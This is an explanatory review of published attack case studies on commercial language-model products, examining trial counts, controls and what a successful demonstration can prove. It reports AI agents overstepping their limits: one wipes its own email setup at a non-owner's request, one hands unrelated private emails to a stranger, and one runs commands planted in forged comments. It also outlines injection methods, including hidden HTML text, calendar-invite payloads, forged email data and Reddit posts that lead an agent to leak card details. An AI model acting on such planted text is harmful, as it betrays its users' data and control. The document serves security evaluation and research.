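# Attack case studies on commercial language-model products: what they prove and what a rigorous test requires

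## What is an attack case study on a commercial language-model product?

An attack case study describes in detail, mainly through examples, one or a few attacks on a named system. For commercial language-model products, such as search chatbots, email assistants and coding tools, it usually covers what the researchers typed or planted, where they put it and what the product did, often with screenshots. The form comes from computer security, where one working exploit is enough to show that a flaw exists. A case study is weaker evidence of how often the attack works, what made it work, or whether a competing product would have resisted it better.

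A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time by calculating which token is likely to come next. Most customers use a model only through a deployed product, which combines the model with the prompts, tools, filters and interface that a company has put around it.

### The parts of a product

The first addition is usually a system prompt, instructions that the developer writes and the software places before the user's words. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) gives the example of a prompt with instructions to act as a concise financial assistant. Many products also retrieve content by searching the web, a document store or a mailbox, and paste what they find into the model's input. Tools let the model's output trigger actions, such as sending a message or opening a page. Memory carries notes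 from one session into the next. Filters, often models themselves, check text on its way in or out and can block it or end the session.

An agent is a product that uses tools repeatedly to finish a task. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a review of 78 papers, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) divide its operation into six steps. The agent receives the system prompt and the user's request. It may fetch documents, and it may write out some reasoning. The model then generates a tool call, naming the tool and its parameters, and the surrounding software executes it. The result goes back into the model's input, and the loop starts again. Wang and colleagues class the system prompt and the user's request as trusted and the tool results as untrusted, since nobody on the product's side fully controls what a web page or an email contains. But the model receives them all in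 one stretch of text, with only written markers between the parts.

An attack on a product differs from an attack on the bare model. Someone testing a bare model types text and gets text back. In a product, a stranger may be able to supply part of the input, and software may execute the output as a command with no person checking it. NIST points out that a model's weaknesses carry over into the products built on it. Each product can also add its own routes of attack.

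A product's safeguards may cover one route of attack and miss another. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) reported in *Not what you've signed up for* that Microsoft's Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak, but that the model complied when such text reached it indirectly. A test of the model alone can therefore miss attacks that only the product makes possible and count attacks that the product's filters would have stopped.

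### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

For example, an email assistant might summarise a user's mailbox under a developer's system prompt that restricts it to discussing the user's mail. The user asks for a summary of the new messages, and one of them, from a stranger, contains a sentence asking the assistant to finish by recommending a certain brand of tea. The software pastes this message into the model's input along with everything else. The assistant returns an accurate enough summary with a line about tea at the end.

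That is an indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places instructions in content the model will read. The stranger had no access to the assistant, and the user hadn't asked about tea. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions to the model, as when a user tells it to disregard the rule about sticking to email and gets a poem. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse, for instance by presenting a request for a threatening letter as role-play.

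The tea example is harmless only because of what the attacker asked for and what the assistant could do. If the same assistant could send mail and search old messages, an attacker could plant a sentence telling it to do both. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C says the worst case is whatever would happen if the attacker had those tools directly. He passes on a design rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant would then have no access to sensitive tools while reading mail from strangers.

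His title refers to an older attack in which text entered into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can reliably prevent that attack because a database engine can keep commands separate from data. A language model has no such separation and predicts the next token from everything in its input. Training and formatting the input so that the model prioritises the developer's instructions makes injection harder but doesn't rule it out. David C thinks it quite possible that there will never be a complete fix. If he is right, it is not very surprising to find an injection that works on a product, and it is more useful to know how easily it works and how much damage it can do.

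Writers disagree on how to distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) separates them partly by who is attacking, since the jailbreaker is typically the user. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) separates them by objective: a jailbreak aims to produce output that breaks the model's content rules, while an injection aims to take over the application's task. An earlier *LLM01* entry from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, treated direct prompt injection and jailbreaking as the same thing, but *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025) makes jailbreaking one form of prompt injection.

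The categories also overlap, since a planted web page can carry a jailbreak. A reader comparing two reports of "prompt injection" should check who supplied the text, how it reached the model, and what the attacker wanted before assuming the reports describe the same thing.

### What outsiders can see

To most researchers, a commercial product is a black box that they can study only through its inputs and outputs. NIST calls an attacker "white-box" if they know the whole system, including the model's weights (the numbers set during training), "black-box" if they have minimal knowledge, and "gray-box" if they fall in between. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 28 describe attacks under black-box conditions.

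Companies have reasons to withhold details of their systems. System prompts can be commercial secrets, as NIST notes, and publishing less about a system may make it harder to attack. NIST still cites researchers who used a small set of fixed queries to extract more than 60% of prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. But an outsider who gets a live product to print what looks like its system prompt has only the product's output as evidence that the prompt is real.

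Black-box testing is realistic because most real attackers also lack access to the product's internals, but it does not show why an attack failed or succeeded. Suppose the email assistant leaves out the line about tea. The model may have disregarded the planted sentence, a filter may have removed it, or the software may have cut the message short before the model received it. The researcher sees the same clean summary in all three cases. If the attack succeeds, the researcher still cannot tell which safeguards were running or whether any of them failed.

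Greshake and colleagues tested an injection attack on GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. The injection worked in small examples but was much less effective in larger applications. Proprietary algorithms choose which pieces of code reach Copilot's model, so the researchers left open whether the attack is feasible in real settings.

### Four kinds of evidence

Case studies, benchmarks, public attack competitions and reports of real incidents are the four common sources of evidence about attacks on language models, and each records different information.

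A case study of the email assistant would name the product, describe the message and show the summary with its line about tea. Its strength is that it describes a real target in enough detail for a reader to follow how the text got in, what the product did with it and which safeguard, if any, was triggered. Researchers often don't record how many messages they tried before this one.

A benchmark is a fixed collection of test cases with a rule for scoring them. Someone building one for email assistants might write several hundred messages with planted instructions, pair them with ordinary user requests, run every pair on several systems and report an attack success rate, the share of runs scored as successful attacks. BIPIA is a benchmark for indirect prompt injection. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports that the BIPIA study found the models it covered broadly vulnerable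 and identified two recurring causes. The models had trouble telling background information from instructions, and they often lacked any awareness that they should ignore instructions in outside content. Because a benchmark records failed attacks as well as successful ones, its results can be compared across systems. But benchmarks usually test a model in a test harness, without the filters and private prompts of a commercial product.

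In a public attack competition, an organiser sets up a target, fixes the goals and lets many people try to reach them. Attackers can adjust their approach after each refusal, which a fixed list of test cases cannot do. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows this research on his weblog, describes a related two-month event run by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Participants tried to break the company's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen text for dangerous content. The results of such events depend heavily on the participants' skill and persistence, so two months of attempts by unmotivated amateurs is a much weaker test than a week of attempts by specialists.

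Incident reports describe attacks that people carried out for their own purposes on systems in use. NIST lists several older ones. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay off Twitter in 2016, after less than 24 hours, because interaction with users had corrupted its behaviour. Spammers tried to retrain Gmail's spam filter with millions of messages. These were poisoning attacks, which corrupt the data a system learns from, rather than prompt injections. Such reports show that attackers had a motive and that the attack worked outside a laboratory. They are a poor guide to how often attacks happen, because attacks that fail or go unnoticed rarely produce a report.

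Published collections can mix these kinds of evidence, so it helps to check whether an entry records harm to real users or a researcher's demonstration. NIST cites ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the non-profit MITRE maintains, for an incident in which attackers misled the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. Cunningham (2026), writing for MITRE, describes an expansion of ATLAS that added case studies and a filter for the maturity of each technique.

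### Two meanings of "control"

The word "control" has two meanings in this field. In experimental science, it is a comparison run that differs from the attack run only in the factor under test. In security, it is a safeguard, such as a filter or a step where the user must confirm an action. Greshake and colleagues use both meanings, writing of attackers who override "employed controls" and, later, of mock applications suitable for "controlled testing". The subject here is experimental controls, including those that test whether a safeguard works, so "control" is used only in the experimental sense and "safeguard" is used for the security sense.

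For the email assistant, the simplest control is the same message without the sentence about tea. If the recommendation still appears, the planted sentence did not cause it. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell made a similar comparison in work that Willison summarises. Their attack text imitated the style in which a model writes its private reasoning. When they reworded the text to remove that style but keep the meaning, average attack success in their dataset fell from 61% to 10%. This is good evidence that the style caused most of the attack's success. Successful examples in the original style could not have shown this on their own, however many there were.

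The same method can test a safeguard. In May 2025 Anthropic published results from about 600 prompt-injection scenarios, including email management, that it ran with and without its safeguards. Claude Opus 4 resisted 71% of the attacks without safeguards and 89% with them. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 resisted 74% and 88%, so the newer model did slightly worse without safeguards and slightly better with them. These small gaps may be noise, but they illustrate how products can rank differently from the models inside them. An outsider attacking the finished product could measure only the results with safeguards on.

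Important decisions can rest on much less evidence. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by cutting off all customers' access to them. By Anthropic's account, which Willison reproduces, the order followed a report of one potential jailbreak of Fable 5. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor software flaws that were already public, and it said other available models could find them without a jailbreak.

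Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed the government's report, said that Fable 5 had refused to review some code for security problems and had then agreed to fix it, which she regarded as the model working as intended. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, and the government's letter contained no specifics. On these accounts, though, the dispute was mainly about whether the output amounted to a bypass and whether other models would have done the same, rather than whether Fable 5 had produced the output. Readers of published case studies face a similar problem in deciding what they can infer from a few successful attacks.

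## What did the main case studies do, and what did they count?

The best-known case studies count different things. One reports a share of applications, another reports a share of runs, and others give no count, only transcripts or videos of successful attacks. To compare them, a reader has to check who played the attacker, what the researchers arranged in advance, and which attempts they included in the total.

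### Transcripts from Bing Chat and a mock assistant

Greshake and colleagues attacked Bing Chat, GitHub Copilot and a mock assistant they built. The mock assistant used OpenAI models and had tools for searching the web, reading the page the user had open, handling email, looking up contacts and keeping notes. These tools returned only content that the researchers had prepared, so nothing could reach a real website or inbox. The researchers set the model's temperature to 0, which makes it choose the most likely token at each step and so makes a run easier to repeat.

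A temperature of 0 suits a demonstration better than a measurement. A deployed product may run at a higher temperature, where the same planted text can succeed on one run and fail on the next. A transcript made at temperature 0 doesn't show how often the attack would succeed under those conditions.

Greshake and colleagues ran several attacks only on the mock. In one, the assistant read an email containing planted text, looked up the user's contacts and sent the text on to them, as a computer worm would. In another, it saved part of the planted text in its notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read back the last conversation, and then the attack resumed, visible as a pirate accent. These runs show what an assistant with such tools could do, but they are weaker evidence about any company's product, because the researchers wrote the system prompt themselves and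 couldn't copy safeguards that companies keep secret.

The researchers attacked Bing Chat through a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser that let the chatbot read whatever page was open. They planted text in HTML comments, which a browser doesn't display, and opened the files from their own computers, so no other user could encounter the attack. Bing Chat also didn't have to find the page, as it would in an attack that relied on search, because the page was already open.

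The Bing Chat tests differed mainly in the attacker's goal. In one conversation, the chatbot got a user posing as a journalist to reveal their name, then put the name in a link. In others, it denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, disparaged the New York Times as a source, or spent so long on hidden tasks that it never answered. The planted text often stated only the goal. Given the goal of convincing users that they had won a gift card, the chatbot added on its own that the offer would soon expire.

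Greshake and colleagues describe their attacks' success rates in words. Attacks "often" worked in more than one of Bing Chat's three chat modes, and an attempt to switch off its search function often succeeded, though not consistently. The only comparison run they mention is in a footnote. Bing Chat summarised an article correctly without planted text, but got it wrong under attack. They left open whether the planted text alone was responsible, because the earlier conversation might have contributed.

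The clearest failure in the study was on Copilot, where the attack was much less effective inside larger programs. Greshake and colleagues don't say how much less effective it was.

They explain why they left success rates to future work. In a chat, whether planted text takes effect depends partly on what the user asks first, and a manipulation that works in one answer has to keep working through the follow-up questions. A fair measurement would have to repeat each attack with different wordings and topics and establish how convincing the output is. They considered this a complex research problem of its own, which seems reasonable for a study introducing the attack.

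They add that the prompts were easy to write, "often working as intended on the very first attempt at writing them", and they left the spelling mistakes of the first drafts in place to show how little polish an attacker needs. This is good evidence that the attacks took little skill, but it does not give a success rate. A prompt that needed only one draft might still work on only some runs, and "often" leaves unclear how many prompts needed rewriting or never worked.

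### Counts of applications and of trials

In *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) increased the number of targets from a handful to 36. Their attacker is a user typing into the application's own input box, and they exclude the poisoned web pages that Greshake and colleagues studied. Much of the harm they consider falls on the company, because attackers can extract its system prompt or use the model it pays for to do their own work.

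Liu and colleagues began with a pilot on ten commercial applications from an online directory, two from each of five categories such as chatbots, writing assistants and code assistants. They combined three known attack techniques with three simple test questions and repeated every attack five times. Very few attacks worked. The two chatbots answered two of the questions every time, but they discounted those results because chatbots are meant to answer questions. One code assistant printed the requested phrase in four runs out of five, inside the web-page code it normally produces, and they considered that weak evidence as well.

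Some attacks failed because the application treated whatever the user typed as material to analyse. A decision-making tool given a command, for example, replied with the command's pros and cons. Other attacks failed because the application accepted or displayed only text in a fixed format, or timed out before a long answer could appear.

Liu and colleagues then built HouYi, a program that tailors its attack to each application. It uses a language model to infer the application's purpose from its ordinary answers. HouYi writes an attack suited to that purpose, checks the response and revises the attack if it failed, which makes it an adaptive attacker.

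The HouYi study tested its attack on the ten pilot applications and 26 more, with five goals: leaking the system prompt, writing unrelated code, altering content, writing spam and getting personal information from users. The researchers ran each attack prompt five times and checked the results by hand. They counted an application as vulnerable if at least one attack on it succeeded. By that rule, 31 of the 36 were vulnerable, the study's headline figure of 86.1%.

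This figure is the share of applications that were vulnerable, not the chance that an attack works, because an application where the attack worked once would count the same as one where it worked every time. Few cases were borderline. The counts Liu and colleagues published for the 31 vulnerable applications add up to 650 successes in 685 runs, or about 95%, and four applications account for all the misses. That total leaves out the five resistant applications, which have no run counts, and doesn't show how many prompts HouYi discarded along the way.

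Liu and colleagues attribute the failed attacks partly to randomness in the models' output, since creative-writing applications often use a high temperature. Some applications also handled errors badly or limited the length of their answers, which unintentionally blocked the attack.

Their caution about chatbots also applies to the headline figure. Both chatbots from the pilot are on the vulnerable list, with five successes out of five for writing unrelated code. But writing a sorting program on request may be normal behavior for a general chatbot. Sending the same request without the attack would have shown whether the attack made any difference.

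The study contains two useful comparisons between attacks. HouYi succeeded on five of the seven pilot applications where the older techniques had failed completely, so an application that withstands one set of attacks may still be vulnerable to another. Liu and colleagues also ran an ablation, a test of how much each part of a method contributes. They used three reduced versions of HouYi, each with only one way of separating the attack from the text around it. The version that relied on special characters did worst and the one that relied on meaning did best, but the version that switched languages succeeded on an application where both of the others failed.

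Liu and colleagues offer explanations for why five applications resisted the attack, but did not test them. Three used models specialised for a narrow task, one processed the model's output heavily before showing it, and one combined the language model with a speech model. The researchers also tried six common safeguards on open-source projects and report that HouYi could get around them, but give no success rates.

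Liu and colleagues asked the companies to check their findings, including the leaked system prompts, and ten confirmed them. Only Notion, Parea and Writesonic agreed to be named. The other applications appear under aliases, so nobody else can retest them. The researchers estimated that Parea could lose $259.20 a day. That figure assumes an attacker running 90,000 tokens a minute through the service around the clock, and nobody observed such a loss.

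Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, counted repeated runs of one product. Their main target was Computer Use, an Anthropic agent that operates a computer and browses the web for its user. They planted posts on the discussion site Reddit that directed the agent to a website they controlled, which contained further instructions. To keep real shoppers away, they invented a product that hardly anyone would search for, an "AI-Enhanced German Refrigerator", and gave it a website and a Reddit forum. They did not save anything entered there.

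The unit of counting was the trial, meaning one run of one scenario from a fresh start. The agent gave away the user's card details in all ten trials of one test, and downloaded and ran an untrustworthy file in all ten trials of another. In a third test, it sent a phishing email to one of the user's contacts in all ten trials, five with each of two messages.

Each of these counts starts with the agent already looking at the planted post. Li and colleagues write that they also tested the full route, starting from the search, to confirm that it worked. They did not measure how often an agent on ordinary errands would come across such a post, because flooding popular forums would have disrupted real users. The ten-out-of-ten result therefore covers only what happens after an agent finds the post. A customer's chance of losing a card number also depends on how often agents find one, which could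 range from almost never to quite often if an attacker posts on a large scale.

The researchers also gave the agent the card details, and for the phishing test they assumed that the user's email login was in the system prompt. In the download test, they told the agent that the file was a VPN client, a program for private internet connections, and asked the agent to install it. They deliberately made the download site look suspicious to see whether the agent would notice.

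When Li and colleagues gave the agent the link to the malicious site directly, the card attack failed in all ten trials. They also tried different posts, and the most effective had no images and barely any justification for visiting the site, but they don't give success rates for each version. Several attacks worked on MultiOn, another web agent, in early tests, but it went offline before they recorded success rates.

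Li and colleagues tested two scientific agents, and the results need to be read separately. One agent, PaperQA, answers questions from a collection of papers. They built a collection of more than 10,000 documents, planted one that claimed to give the best method for making a certain chemical, and asked PaperQA for the best method. It retrieved the planted document in all 100 trials. That is a large count for these studies, but it measures retrieval, an early step in the attack, and the question closely matched the planted claim.

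The case study of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, reports that every trial produced instructions for a nerve agent, but doesn't say how many trials there were. In part of this work, the user was the attacker and reworded a request that ChemCrow would otherwise have blocked. Those runs test a jailbreak and don't show whether planted papers can mislead an honest chemist.

### Videos and chat logs

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) cover many outcomes but do not count runs. They attacked Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. In a typical attack, the attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. The instructions take effect only after the victim asks about upcoming events and the software pastes the title into the model's input. Google had built the assistant so that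 one component agent could not launch another directly. To get around this, the researchers planted instructions for the assistant to act only after an ordinary reply from the user.

The researchers varied the attack's outcome more than anything else. After a user asked about the calendar, the assistant read out abuse, recommended a crowdfunding project or deleted an event. It also switched on a boiler, opened an apartment's windows, started a video call with the user on camera and sent the titles of six meetings to an outside website.

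Nassi and colleagues list 14 scenarios and write that they recorded videos of all of them, but their text describes new demonstrations for only 11. For disinformation, they rely on an earlier blog post by someone else. They argue that phishing would work because the assistant had shown a link to a crowdfunding page, and an attacker could substitute a malicious one. They also argue that a worm would work because the assistant leaked email data, and an attacker could use the same method to collect contacts and write to them. These inferences are sensible, but counting all 14 scenarios as observed attacks would be overcounting.

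The videos are convincing evidence that the planted text caused the assistant's actions, since an assistant is very unlikely to open the windows because somebody thanked it. They don't show how many tries each recording took. Coverage of the products is also uneven, since the study links most outcomes to only one of the three assistants, and the attacks that launch other apps work only on Android. The study is also inconsistent about how some of the planted text arrived. The main text says the abuse and the crowdfunding link came through a calendar title, while the summary table lists a Google document.

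Nassi and colleagues concede that a stranger's invitation may not reach the calendar automatically if the user has changed the settings. They expect most people to keep the default but have no data on how many do. They also assigned the risk scores for the 14 scenarios rather than measuring the risk.

The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google asked them to include a statement in which it described the techniques as "theoretical", although it had received the videos. It also said it had since added confirmation steps, stricter handling of links and better detection of injected text. Google validated those changes with internal tests. The paper doesn't include a rerun of the 14 scenarios against the new safeguards, so outsiders have to rely on Google's account of how well they work.

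In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied a laboratory deployment, not a commercial product. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to memory, tools and messaging. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had a virtual machine, an email account and access to Discord, a chat service. The researchers placed no limits on tool use and let the agents edit their own operating instructions.

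Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to break them. Shapira and colleagues wanted to establish that serious vulnerabilities exist, and they say explicitly that they weren't estimating failure rates. They chose eleven incidents to write up as case studies, not all of which are attacks. In one, the company hosting Kimi K2.5 repeatedly cut off answers on politically sensitive subjects, which a user would experience as an unexplained error.

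The case studies include enough of each conversation for readers to judge them. In one, a researcher who didn't own the agent asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it wiped its own local email setup. Shapira and colleagues call this response disproportionate. Their account also shows that the researcher kept pressing for deletion and approved the wipe twice, and that the email was still in the online mailbox afterwards.

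Unlike most of these studies, theirs reports failed attempts in some detail. One researcher tried four times to trap agents in an endless loop:

- Asked to watch for changed files, an agent checked for about three minutes and stopped.
- Asked to watch a file that changed with every check, it left two background programs running with no end condition.
- Told to compare notes with a second agent, it set off about six minutes of confusion, which ended without outside help.
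- Told to keep replying to each other, two agents went on for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

Publishing only the last attempt would have made the attack look far more dependable. The same is true of a case in which an agent refused to give a researcher the social security number in an email but forwarded the whole email, number included, when asked. Shapira and colleagues also report five cases in which the agents resisted, including a refusal to help forge email and a rejected attempt at manipulation.

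There is still no denominator for these failures, because nobody defined in advance what would count as an attempt. The researchers have published the full Discord logs, so someone could try to reconstruct one, but the resulting failure rate would describe an unstable system. Scheduled tasks often failed to run, people made repairs, and the team upgraded OpenClaw partway through. The study also can't show whether Claude or Kimi resisted better, because the agents on each model had different owners, tasks and attackers. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the system was at an early stage and say they did not aim to criticise an unfinished product.

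### Product attacks alongside rates for models

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) reports both attacks on named products and proper success rates, but the two parts measure different things. The attacks use planted text that imitates information the agent trusts, rather than giving it orders. For example, an attacker can format part of an email's body so that the model mistakes it for a second email from a colleague. The agent then continues the user's task using the forged information.

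Choi and colleagues demonstrated the method on three browser agents (Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser), which clicked on things the attacker had chosen. They also attacked three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI). In one attack, a comment on a software project appeared to come from the project's maintainer, and the agent ran the commands in it. In another, a forged tool result led an agent to accept a code change without reviewing it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied when the paper was written.

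In tests on six models, the forged text succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases when the data was in JSON, a common format for structured data, and in 33.3% to 100.0% when it was part of a web page. Choi and colleagues also compared their attack with ordinary injected instructions on agents protected by recent safeguards. The ordinary instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time and the forged data up to 50.0%. This comparison is the paper's most informative result because it shows that a safeguard can be almost perfect against one attack and fail half the time against a closely related one. But none of these rates should be quoted as the chance of a successful attack on a product such as Claude Code. The attack also assumes that the attacker knows how the agent formats its data, which the researchers consider realistic.

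In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) studied the products less directly, by counting published attacks. They describe an attack as a chain of up to seven stages, from getting text into the model's input to achieving the attacker's final goal, and apply this scheme to 36 studies and incidents. They conclude that attacks have grown from about three stages to five over three years. Nassi is a co-author, and their examples include the attacks on Gemini.

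The abstract of Brodt and colleagues' paper reports 21 or more attacks with four or more stages, but the introduction reports 15 or more. The difference may be left over from an earlier draft, or it may reflect how much judgement the sorting takes, since they say that the boundaries between stages aren't always sharp. Their collection includes only attacks that somebody thought worth publishing. Longer chains may mean that attackers have become more capable, but over the same years products also gained tools and memory, and researchers had a reason to show something new.

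### Trials, comparisons and failures in each study

The table leaves out the survey by Brodt and colleagues, which contains no attacks of its own. "Versions named" refers to versions of the model or product under attack.

| Study | Target | Trials | Comparison runs | Versions named | Failures reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greshake and colleagues | Mock assistant, Bing Chat, GitHub Copilot | No count | One article, with and without planted text | Model names, such as GPT-4 | Weaker effect in larger programs; some inconsistent attacks on Bing Chat |
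| Liu and colleagues | 36 applications, most under aliases | Five per attack prompt; headline figure per application | Older attacks on ten applications; three cut-down versions of HouYi | Three products by name | Five resistant applications; misses on four others |
| Li and colleagues | Computer Use, MultiOn, PaperQA, ChemCrow | Ten per attack on Computer Use; 100 on PaperQA; no count for the others | Direct link against planted post; different posts, without rates | Product names | All ten trials with the direct link |
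| Nassi and colleagues | Gemini on the web and on phones, Google Assistant | No count; 14 scenarios, eleven with new demonstrations | None | Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.5 Pro, as examples | None |
| Shapira and colleagues | Six OpenClaw agents in a laboratory | No overall count; eleven case studies | No planned comparisons | Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5 | Five cases of resistance; failed attempts within other cases |
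| Choi and colleagues | Six browser and coding agents; six models | Success rates for models; proofs of concept for products | Forged data against injected instructions, with safeguards on | Product names | Failure rates for models |

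## What does a successful demonstration prove?

A successful demonstration proves that an attack was possible on one product, in one set-up, on one day. People often use it to support more than that. They make at least five kinds of claim about attacks on deployed products, and the evidence required grows from one to the next:

1. The attack is possible. One genuine success is enough, as long as the attack caused it.
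2. The attack can be repeated. It has to work again from a fresh start, preferably when somebody else runs it.
3. The attack is frequent, meaning that it usually works. This needs a count of successes and failures across tasks and wordings that resemble ordinary use.
4. This product is weaker than that one. Researchers have to attack both with the same goals, the same number of tries and the same rule for success, and find a gap too large to be luck.
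5. Users face a given risk. This needs data on how often users encounter the attack and what it costs them, as well as how often it works.

Suppose a researcher sends the email assistant the message about tea, and the recommendation appears in the summary. The researcher cannot tell from this one result whether the attack works every time or one time in fifty. It might fail on the second try, because the model may answer differently. The result also does not show whether the attack works on rival assistants, since nobody tried one, or how many strangers send such messages.

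Li and colleagues reported ten successes in ten trials for their attacks on Computer Use. This result shows that an attack can be repeated. It also suggests a high success rate for that post and task, but not for the tasks people usually give such an agent.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a hypothetical medical trial to distinguish descriptions, inferences and evaluations. After three years, 65% of the patients on a new treatment are alive, against 40% of those on standard care. As a description of those patients, this is beyond dispute. Extending it to other patients is an inference, which depends on how well the trial represents them. Calling the treatment superior is an evaluation, which also requires deciding that three-year survival is the right measure, given side effects and cost. Similarly, "the assistant recommended the tea"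 is a description, "the assistant is easy to hijack" is an inference, and "the assistant is less safe than its competitor" is an evaluation.

### The case for existence proofs

Chouldechova and colleagues criticise comparisons of attack success rates, but they exempt red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults) when it serves as an "existence proof". There is a strong defence of such work, which produces examples of bad behaviour without trying to measure anything.

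Shapira and colleagues point out that one counterexample is enough to show that a system is vulnerable, while showing that it is robust takes extensive evidence. If a company claims that its assistant never sends mail without the user's approval, one unapproved email refutes the claim, even if the assistant behaved correctly in a thousand other runs.

How much a counterexample proves depends on what the company claimed. If the company claimed only that its filter stops most attacks, one successful attack doesn't contradict that claim. The demonstration can still be useful if it reveals a new consequence or a way around a specific safeguard.

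An attacker may also need only one success. Nassi and colleagues point out that sending a malicious calendar invitation to more people takes almost no extra effort. If an attack works on one recipient in 200, sending it to 20,000 people will produce about 100 victims. A company can't dismiss an attack just because it usually fails, but it would still want to know the success rate to estimate whether to expect 100 victims or 10,000.

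Open-ended probing finds failures that are missing from benchmarks, which contain only those their designers thought of. One example is the agent in Shapira and colleagues' study that wiped its own email setup to protect a secret. The next day, its owner asked it to post a summary of the previous day. Its post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, revealed that the secret existed. Acquaintances outside the laboratory then told the researchers that another agent had put this one on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials.

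Probably no one would have written a test for that in advance. Other discoveries are easy to turn into tests afterwards. One researcher asked an agent that belonged to someone else for a list of recent emails, saying that time was running out. He received a file listing 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him. When he asked for the text of the emails, the agent gave him the contents of nine that had nothing to do with him. A benchmark designer could now write many variations on that request.

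A company can often repair a flaw without knowing its rate. If an assistant can leak private data by opening a link, the developer can restrict such links whether the trick works 5% or 95% of the time. After Nassi and colleagues sent Google their report and videos, Google asked for 90 days to develop and deploy mitigations. Rates become useful when a company must decide which of several flaws to fix first or check whether a repair worked.

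### Failures, targets and generalisation

Case studies seldom report all the failed attempts, so a reader who sees only a successful transcript cannot tell whether the attack works every time or only rarely. If an attack has a 1% chance of working on each independent attempt, its chance of working at least once in K attempts is 1 − 0.99^K, which is 39% for 50 attempts and 98% for 392.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how often repeated requests succeed without a jailbreak. They put 160 requests from an earlier jailbreak study to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model, and sampled 50 answers to each at a very high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The earlier study had reported 31% for a single attempt and 88% for its best jailbreak. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the two teams used different judges and many of the requests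 were fairly mild. Still, a researcher who keeps trying can get a striking transcript and wrongly credit the wording of the last prompt.

The choice of target can mislead in the same way. If ten assistants are equally vulnerable and an attack succeeds against each of them 10% of the time, a researcher who tries each assistant once has a 65% chance of at least one success. If the researcher then writes up the assistant that failed, it will look weaker than the other nine, although it is no worse. The problem is larger if researchers start with products that already look weak, which is a sensible way to hunt for flaws, because their results then describe the weaker end of the market.

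Reviews of published attacks have the same problems. For *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2024), Rossi, Michel and colleagues searched papers, forums and social media during 2023 and sorted the attacks they found into ten classes. They included an attack only if several sources documented it well or they could verify it themselves using ChatGPT and GPT-3. They didn't record which attacks developers had since patched. They also chose not to test indirect injections, partly because a realistic test could mean leaving malicious content on a public web page.

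These rules are reasonable for a catalogue, but the result lists attacks that worked at least once and leaves out where they fail. Rossi and colleagues concede that most had been demonstrated on only one or two interfaces. They assumed that many would work on others, either directly or after "moderate to significant altering". An attack that needs significant altering for each new product is arguably a different attack each time. The pilot by Liu and colleagues is a reason for caution about assuming that attacks transfer, since known techniques rarely worked when they tried them on ten commercial applications.

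### How a demonstration becomes a risk rating

Nassi and colleagues claimed that attacks on Gemini are possible, then assessed the risk to its users. They think the industry underestimates these attacks, and they rated 14 scenarios to support that view. Using a method adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars, they gave each scenario an impact and a likelihood, then looked up the combination in a grid.

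Impact is the worst of four ratings, for financial, operational, safety and privacy damage. For example, a financial loss above $10,000 or any leak of the user's emails is critical. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker. The middle column below follows the researchers' written description of the attacks, and the right-hand column gives their scores for the same attacks with a set of proposed safeguards in place.

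| Factor | Without the safeguards | With the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop) | 1 (a cluster of specialised processors) |
| Expertise | 2 (a computing graduate) | 1 (an AI researcher with a PhD) |
| Window of opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 (any time) |
| Knowledge | 2 (the user's email address) | 0 (how the safeguards work) |
| Preparation time | 3 (under a day) | 0 (several months) |
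| User interaction | 2 (a common request) | 2 (a common request) |
| Average | 2.5 | 1.17 |

An average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely". Every scenario gets that rating except phishing. Phishing requires the user to type in personal details, which lowers its score for user interaction to 0 and its rating to "likely".

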